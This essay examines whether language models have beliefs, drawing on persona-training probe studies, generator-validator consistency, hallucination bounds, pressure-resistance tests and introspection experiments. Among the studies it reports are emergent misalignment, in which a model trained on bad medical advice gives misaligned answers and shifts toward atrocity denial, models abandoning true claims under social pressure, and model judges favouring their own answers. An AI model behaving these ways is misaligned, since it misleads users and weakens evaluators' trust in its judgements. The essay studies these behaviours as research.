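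*Fictionalism about Personas* defends a third option, that the Assistant is a fictional character. "The Assistant believes that Canberra is the capital" would be true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, likewise explains conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Unlike Holmes, though, an assistant with the right tools can book someone a flight to Canberra. A fictionalist could reply that the program made the booking, just as the puppeteer does the kicking when a puppet kicks. But then something in the program must carry the information that the parliament is in Canberra and use it to pick a flight, and the question is again whether that is a belief.

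### Which thing would be the believer

The believer, if there is one, could be the network's weights, the computer running them, or the character the network plays. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a "thread", a virtual entity that lasts as long as a conversation and its memory. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really has beliefs.

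The weights are a poor candidate for what we talk to, because the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. In one, the model may be playing Darwin and affirming an outdated theory, while in another it may be explaining to a student why the theory is wrong. If the weights believed everything they produced, they would believe both that the theory is true and that it is wrong. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one machine serves many users and a single conversation can move between machines. Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on these mechanical details and leaves out experience. Experience matters less for the question of belief, since most theories of belief don't require it.

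The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no single individual is present throughout the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his argument that a data centre in Vancouver may process one reply, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the one after that. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, where even good notes don't make the doctors one person.

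The essay replies that an online shopping cart also exists on many machines, and nobody concludes that the cart is an illusion. It also objects to the comparison with doctors, because two doctors reading the same notes have different brains and different lives, whereas each data centre runs the same weights on the same text, and that text is all the model has to go on. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) also argues against Birch's view that the characters exist only in the user's mind.

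Birch's argument is about whether a companion persists, but a belief requires less persistence than a companion does. If a user says that her flight leaves at six, the information only has to last from one reply to the next, and the transcript preserves it wherever each reply is computed. A bigger problem for treating the thread as the believer is that one conversation can contain several characters. If a user asks for a debate between Darwin and Marie Curie, the two may contradict each other, and it would be odd to say that the thread believes what both of them say. The character is then the better candidate, provided it is more than a part the model is playing.

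### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether language models believe what they say when playing a part. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a language model write 120 false statements that the persona would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of his time thought filled all space. For comparison, they had it write 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

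They gave models these personas in four ways:

- A prompt described the persona and told the model what it would and wouldn't know.
- The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, written in the first person, without naming the persona.
- Fine-tuning adjusted the weights on 300 answers that another model had written in character.
- Character training taught the model to prefer replies that fitted a short description of the character's voice and outlook over its own usual replies, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

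They compared these with emergent misalignment, which Marks and colleagues explain by a change of character. Here the researchers trained the model on bad medical advice, with no historical persona. After this training, 6% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions counted as misaligned, up from none before.

Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to test whether the model registered a statement as true. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement in a reference set scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also put a false claim into the model's previous reply and challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the main results for Llama 3.3 70B.

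| Training | Change in probe score | Claims defended | Later answers that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on in-character answers gave the persona's identity in 98.4% of their answers to questions such as where they were born, according to another model's grading. But they usually withdrew the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character.

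The same models defended 64.9% of the true statements that their personas would have accepted, so they seem to have retained some information about which statements are really true. The prompt for Darwin described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, but acting out that modesty should have affected how the models defended true and false statements alike.

The probe results in the table aren't fully comparable. The +0.05 is the average rise in the scores of the persona's false beliefs. The +0.124 is how much more those scores rose than the scores of false statements the persona would have rejected. The +0.28 comes from a different set of falsehoods, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The ranking is still plausible, but the figures don't establish that emergent misalignment changed the model's beliefs more than twice as much as character training did.

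The figure for character training also depends on where and how the researchers measured it. The +0.124 came from layer 30, but in a separate check the original probe did no better than chance around that layer when statements appeared in chat format. At layer 56, where the original probe did work in that format, a probe retrained on the new model gave +0.201. The original probe gave only +0.04 there, though the shift reappeared when the researchers reset the scale for the new model. Character training evidently changed something, but it is hard to say how much.

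### Whether the probe tracks belief or plausibility

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the personas' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for true statements from the same era. The training raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. That score can't be read as the original model being 38% confident in the aether, because false statements that the personas would have rejected had similar scores, and the researchers had set the zero point with much simpler statements.

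Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They ruled out one alternative, that the probe detects what the persona would say. A second probe could separate false statements that a persona would accept from those it would reject with 95.2% accuracy, and it used a direction in the activations almost unrelated to the truth direction. The original probe could still be tracking general plausibility. A false claim that once convinced educated people is likely to sound more plausible than a random falsehood, and training on plainly true and plainly false statements gives a probe little basis for distinguishing plausibility from truth.

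The models fine-tuned on in-character answers were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, as we would expect if the probe measures something that matters for behaviour. The rate of defending them rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above it. This could still be due to plausibility, since plausible claims are easier to defend. But the relationship was nearly as strong for the change in each statement's score during training, which is harder to explain by how plausible the statement was at the start.

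In the model with emergent misalignment, the two measures gave different results. The 56% in the table covers all 13 categories of false claims in that test, including harmless ones like "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The model also defended claims in these harmless categories at high rates, although their probe scores had hardly changed (+0.01). It defended only 35% of the true statements that the researchers had put in its replies, a lower rate than for falsehoods. Much of its defence of false claims was therefore not a sign of belief. The rise in probe scores for atrocity denial is better evidence, because it was specific to that kind of content. The rise was even larger with the original model's probe.

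The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the misaligned model and models trained to play a persona, though Sturgeon and colleagues checked this with only one persona. They trained models on in-character answers for Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples and the same settings as for the misaligned model. With 7,049 examples, the probe score of her false beliefs rose by 0.17, but the model defended only 3.3% of them. With emergent misalignment, the score rose by 0.44 and the model defended 45.8%.

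### Telling a changed belief from a new role

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on in-character answers selects a character that the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. Marks and colleagues would describe emergent misalignment as a change of character as well. The probe results don't show which description is right. The scores rose most for Holocaust denial and praise of dictators, which have nothing to do with medicine but are what one might expect from a malicious character. If the model did take on such a character, then doing so can change what it registers as true, and playing a part may not be clearly distinct from having a belief.

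Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran into the same problem without any training. They told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. When they questioned Gemini later, they found it very difficult to get it to drop this identity, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect.

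Smith and colleagues contrast this with more theatrical prompts. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to tell the president whether classified documents were safe. Its reply included stage directions about snapping to attention. After such scenarios, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told it could stop role-playing. It also judged the statement that it was Qwen to be a much more plausible prompt than the theatrical ones. We would expect these differences if Gemini accepted the statement about Qwen as information but treated the theatrical prompts as fiction.

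But the model might also have kept up the Qwen identity because it was trained to follow such instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt this because the instruction to pretend had a weaker effect. Still, a model could follow both instructions faithfully and behave differently, since being told to pretend, unlike being told "You are Qwen", suggests that the pretence may end.

We can usually infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants. If a dog that wants food runs to the kitchen, it probably thinks there is food there. Smith and colleagues point out that we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, it also only produces text, so we have no other behavior to compare with its words.

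If Marks and colleagues are right, a model asked to stop role-playing replies as the Assistant, which is another character. From that reply we can learn that Darwin and the Assistant disagree about the aether, but not whether the network believes what either of them says.

Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that can take actions. An actor playing a Victorian doctor may prescribe leeches to a patient on stage, but if someone in the audience collapses, he will call an ambulance. Researchers could give a model the same part and control of what looks like a real pharmacy, then see what it orders when a real patient seems to need treatment. If it orders leeches, it may believe they work, or it may have mistaken the patient for part of the play.

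## Whether a model stands by what it has produced

If a student writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, her teacher can show her the sentence the next day and ask whether it is right. If she crosses it out without looking anything up, she probably never believed it firmly. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way, because one network can act both as a generator, which produces an answer, and as a validator, which judges whether a given answer is correct. If a model often rejects its own answers, it can't believe all of them.

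### Why a model may reject its own answer

Suppose a model is asked to name Australia's capital and give a reason, and it happens to sample "Sydney" although "Canberra" was more probable. Because an answer is usually followed by a reason that supports it, the model may add that the federal parliament meets in Sydney. If someone asks in a new conversation where the parliament meets, the context no longer contains the sampled "Sydney", and the model will probably answer Canberra.

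*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in two early chatbot models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. The models justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 isn't prime because it is 3 × 3,577 (which is 10,731).

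The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Asked separately, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3.

Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the first word was always the most probable one and these errors weren't due to chance in sampling. They think the models erred because they nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and a network can't test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces one word. The models made far fewer errors when prompted to reason step by step before answering. Newer models usually reason first, though a mistake early in the reasoning can still lead to others.

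The rejection rates may overstate how well GPT-4 recognizes its own errors. The researchers asked it only about claims from wrong explanations, so a model that tended to say no would also have scored well. But if the figures are roughly right, GPT-4 didn't believe most of the reasons it gave and produced them because they fitted the answer, much as a person who has blurted something out may then look for an argument to support it.

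### What agreement would look like

Even without such errors, a generator and a validator should give different probabilities, because a generator has to choose among all the correct answers and so may hardly ever produce a correct but unusual one. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how the two probabilities should be related in a rational agent that may be unsure which answers are correct.

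Let V be the agent's probability that a certain answer is correct. Let G be the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a correct one, and G′ the probability that it gives it when asked for an incorrect one. The agent first settles on one possible list of correct answers, choosing each list as often as it thinks that list is right. It then picks from the list if asked for a correct answer, and from everything else if asked for an incorrect one. It follows that

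V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × r

where r is how often the agent picks the answer from the incorrect ones when it counts as incorrect, divided by how often it picks it from the correct ones when it counts as correct.

For example, a chemist might be 90% sure that oganesson, a very heavy artificial element, is a noble gas, and have no favourites among the 118 elements. If oganesson is a noble gas, there are seven noble gases and she names it one time in seven, so G is 0.9/7, or about 0.13. If it isn't, 112 elements are not noble gases, so G′ is 0.1/112, or about 0.0009. Dividing G by G′ gives 144. The factor r is 7/112, or 1/16, and 144/16 is 9, which is the odds for a probability of 90%. The chemist is consistent, even though she names oganesson only 13% of the time while being 90% sure that it is a noble gas.

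Nobody can measure r in a real language model, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is about 1. If r is the same for every answer to a question, this assumption doesn't affect which answers rank highest, but it can badly distort the credence. In the example, it would turn 90% into 99.3%.

They tested the idea on three tasks: following detailed writing instructions, programming, and naming members of a category. Without any correction, the correlation between the generator's and the validator's scores was 0.16, 0.34 and 0.32. Correcting for G′ raised it to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.48. So unusual wording or unusual answers explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains. Training a model to make its generator agree with its validator raised the correlation to as much as 0.76 on programming, but that doesn't show that the two expressed the same beliefs before the training.

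Rodriguez and colleagues call V the model's "belief" that an answer is correct, but they put the word in quotation marks and concede that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a question. They measure V as the probability that the model replies "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Like G, this is the probability of a word, and Li and colleagues found that such probabilities can be incoherent.

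The validator's probability has one advantage as evidence of belief, which is that the only options are "yes" and "no", so a correct answer doesn't get a lower probability for being rare. But a "yes" is weak evidence unless the model would have said "no" to a wrong answer. "Correct" may also mean only that the answer meets the task's requirements. One of the writing tasks asked for an email with at least ten placeholders such as "[name]", and a model can accept an email as meeting this requirement without believing anything in it.

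### Recognising more than it can recall

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had models propose answers and then give the probability that each was true. These ratings were well calibrated on many kinds of task, and they improved when the researchers first showed the model several of its other answers. That improvement gives some support for treating the spread of a model's samples as a sign of its uncertainty.

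Peter West and colleagues suggested in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024) that a model may produce impressive work that it doesn't understand. If so, it would be a poor judge of its own output. For facts, however, recent evidence mostly suggests otherwise.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared how well models produce facts with how well they verify them. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on ten paraphrases of each. They then tested whether the models could name the cure, accept the right one and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to verify the facts before it learned to produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models soon became unable to produce many of the invented ones, but could often still recognise them.

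Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT 5.4. For basketball games from around 2013, it produced the correct final score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Verification is easier to get right by guessing, but guessing doesn't account for the whole gap. If the model reliably verified the scores of some games and guessed at random on the rest, it would need to verify 68% of them reliably to average 84%, which is more than the 50% it produced correctly.

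People show the same difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall an old teacher's name may recognise it at once. If she has to guess and gets it wrong, we wouldn't conclude that she believed her answer. A wrong score from GPT 5.4 may be a similar guess. A model's failure to produce a fact also doesn't show that it lacks the belief.

But recognition has its own problems. When the researchers replaced one answer in the training texts with another, the models switched to producing the new answer but, when asked, often accepted both. That isn't always a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures. But a position on the weekly American record charts normally belongs to one song, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept the wrong song for a position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. Familiarity could produce this result, as when a person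 recognises a man in a police line-up because she saw him on the bus.

### Judging other models' answers

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could check answers to unsolved questions. They first measured the models' checking on 500 very hard exam questions with known answers. As models became more capable, their accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than their accuracy at answering. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in this comparison, answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged answers with 65% accuracy.

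Those two numbers aren't comparable. If at most 20% of the answers are correct, a program that rejects everything is right at least 80% of the time. In a later test on 500 answers, only 13% were correct, so rejecting everything would have been right 87% of the time. The most accurate system, which combined repeated checks by two models, was right 85.4% of the time. It could somewhat distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, since 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, about three times the share among all answers. But it also rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

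Nie and colleagues found that simple validators especially overrated answers from their own model or developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers more than those of other models, and OpenAI's models overrated each other's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated answers from all the models. Stricter procedures removed most of this bias.

If models tend to approve text that they or related models wrote, a model's approval is weak evidence that it believes the text, because it might have approved a wrong answer too. Rejection is more informative because it goes against that tendency.

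### Why weak judgement leads to false output

Kalai and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that errors in telling valid from invalid statements put a lower limit on how often a model produces false statements. Their result applies to models trained to match the distribution of their data and assumes that the data contain no errors.

Divide all the plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for how many texts each contains. Now set a test. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E. Use the language model as a classifier by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

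rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it counts as valid and their share of the training data. It is small if the model has matched the frequencies in its data well.

Suppose the model makes errors on 10% of the test items, there are 100 times as many possible errors as valid texts, and δ is 0.02. Then at least 17% of its output will be false (0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17).

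The two kinds of mistake on the test explain why. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model gives it very little probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability that should have gone to valid texts must go to other texts. The last two terms of the formula allow for the part that doesn't go to errors.

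For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the date gives each answer a probability of 1/365, which is just below 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the errors but also rejects the valid half of the test, so its error rate is 50%. Because it counts no texts as valid, δ is zero. The formula then gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on how often the model answers wrongly. The model will actually be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

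This model doesn't believe the date it produces. It gives that date the same probability as every other date, and it produces a date only because texts of this kind contain one. If post-training taught it to write "I don't know" instead, it would stop making the error. This is consistent with the rule, because the model would no longer match the frequencies in its data, and δ would be close to 1.

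The classifier in the proof is a cut-off applied to the generator's probabilities, not the validator that Zhang and colleagues questioned in a separate session. A model could therefore produce many false statements and still reject them all when asked. The limit also works in only one direction, so a model that passes the test perfectly might still produce falsehoods for other reasons.

### Standing by an answer under pressure

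A model may accept its answer when first asked and abandon it as soon as someone objects. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with five claims that most people would never give up: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that Madrid is Spain's capital, that evolution is true and that the Moon landings happened. In 20-turn conversations, they applied social pressure and general philosophical doubt but gave no evidence against the claims themselves.

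Eight models available in October 2025 all gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often held out longer, and social pressure that had worked on the older models no longer did. But for each successor, the researchers found a conversation that led it to give way.

Sokol and colleagues argue that people hold on to their core beliefs even when they lose an argument about them. For example, someone who can't refute Zeno's argument that motion is impossible will still get out of the way of a bus. None of the models stuck to its claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the challenge. The researchers take this as evidence that the claims were not among the models' core beliefs.

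However, the study set a low bar for giving way. Suspending judgement was enough, and a model counted as having given way at a turn if it did so in one of five runs. The researchers also didn't try the same conversations on people. Some models may have been playing along, because although Sokol and colleagues excluded replies presented as hypothetical, they accept that a model could have been pretending without saying so. One of GPT-4o's replies reads more like a story than a change of mind. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, the model described the Sun circling like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room.

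In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tried to predict which beliefs would hold. Suppose a model assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats it as possible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo seems more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, Dies and colleagues take the other statements that the model doesn't reject and calculate what share of them leave the belief's probability above a threshold when the model takes them as given. If 176 out of 200 statements do, the belief's stability is 0.88.

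They estimated these probabilities with truth probes in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Average stability was typically 0.88 for claims about where cities are, 0.74 for claims about what words mean and 0.71 for claims about what drugs treat. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model about each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs.

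The effects were consistent in direction but small, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. The measure also counted any change in confidence, including increases. Even so, the result suggests that how firmly a model holds to an answer depends partly on what else it accepts, as we would expect of a belief. If all its answers gave way equally easily, the model would look more like one that repeats whatever the last speaker wanted to hear.

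### Whether a model meant what it said

People can also disown words without considering whether they are true. A man who says "bread" when he meant "bed" will call it a slip. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do something similar.

A researcher showed models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He filled in each reply himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

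To find out how the model detected the inserted reply, Lindsey calculated a pattern of activations that represents bread and added it to the network's activations on the sentence before that reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its own word and made up a reason why it had come to mind, though in one case the reason was so odd that the model backed down.

He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for a different word, to check that the effect depended on the pattern matching the reply. Adding the right pattern after the inserted word, over the question that followed, did not have the same effect. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence accurately, so the change hadn't simply made it read "bread" into it. The model seems to compare the word in its reply with something it computed before the reply, a little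 as a person might check a remark against what they had meant to say.

Lindsey measured how much less often models disowned the word after the change. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and it peaked when he made the change slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. In a separate experiment, he told models that he might insert a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an inserted thought only about 20% of the time, even under the best conditions. He calls these abilities highly unreliable and thinks the mechanism behind them could be quite shallow. The method also puts the network in a state it would never reach in ordinary use.

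If the random-number generator picks a very improbable word, the network has the same text and the same earlier activations as if a researcher had typed that word, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. A model that disowns inserted words should therefore also disown very improbable words it sampled itself. We would expect this if the network's probabilities, rather than each sampled word, express what it was about to say.

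But a speaker can mean to say something without believing it, as a liar does. Whether "bread" came to mind is also a question about the model rather than about bread, so the experiment tests whether a model treats a word as its own, not whether it takes any statement to be true.

A model may also register more about its own states than its answers report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, but its internal activations, when translated into words, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to the insertions from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial may therefore partly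 reflect how it has learned to talk about itself.

### Who could judge a picture

StyleGAN can't take its picture of the red-haired girl as input or answer questions about her. Hinton's digit network can label the 2 it has generated. But it has to choose one of ten digit labels for any image, even an image of a shoe, so its label is weak evidence that it stands by the 2.

The obvious candidate for StyleGAN is its discriminator, which judged a great many of the generator's pictures during training. In theory, if half of the images it sees are real, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

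D(x) = d(x) / (d(x) + g(x))

where d is the density of real photographs at x and g is the density of generated images. The score is the probability that the image is real. If faces like the girl's are three times as common among generated images as among photographs, her score is 0.25, and the discriminator rejects her.

That score has little to do with whether she exists. Some people do have eyes of two different colours. If the generator drew such people three times as often as they appear in the photographs, the discriminator would score their pictures at 0.25 as well. If the generator drew them too rarely, their pictures would score above 0.5. The scores become less informative as the generator improves, and if it matched the photographs perfectly, every image would get exactly 0.5.

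The discriminator is also a separate network with an opposing goal. A website of generated faces needs only the generator and can run without the discriminator. Even if we count the two networks as a single system, the generator doesn't come to believe its samples are real by fooling the discriminator, just as a forger doesn't come to believe that his painting is a Vermeer by fooling an expert.

A chatbot that can both make and examine images is a better case. It can look at a portrait it has made and report that one hand has six fingers. This is a judgement about the picture, and the question of whether the person exists still doesn't arise. But if a user asks how blood flows through the heart and the chatbot draws a diagram, the diagram can be wrong about hearts because it answers a question. The user can then ask the chatbot whether the arrows point the right way. If it accepts the correct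 diagram and rejects one with the arrows reversed, we have about as much reason to say it believes what it drew as we would if it had answered in words.
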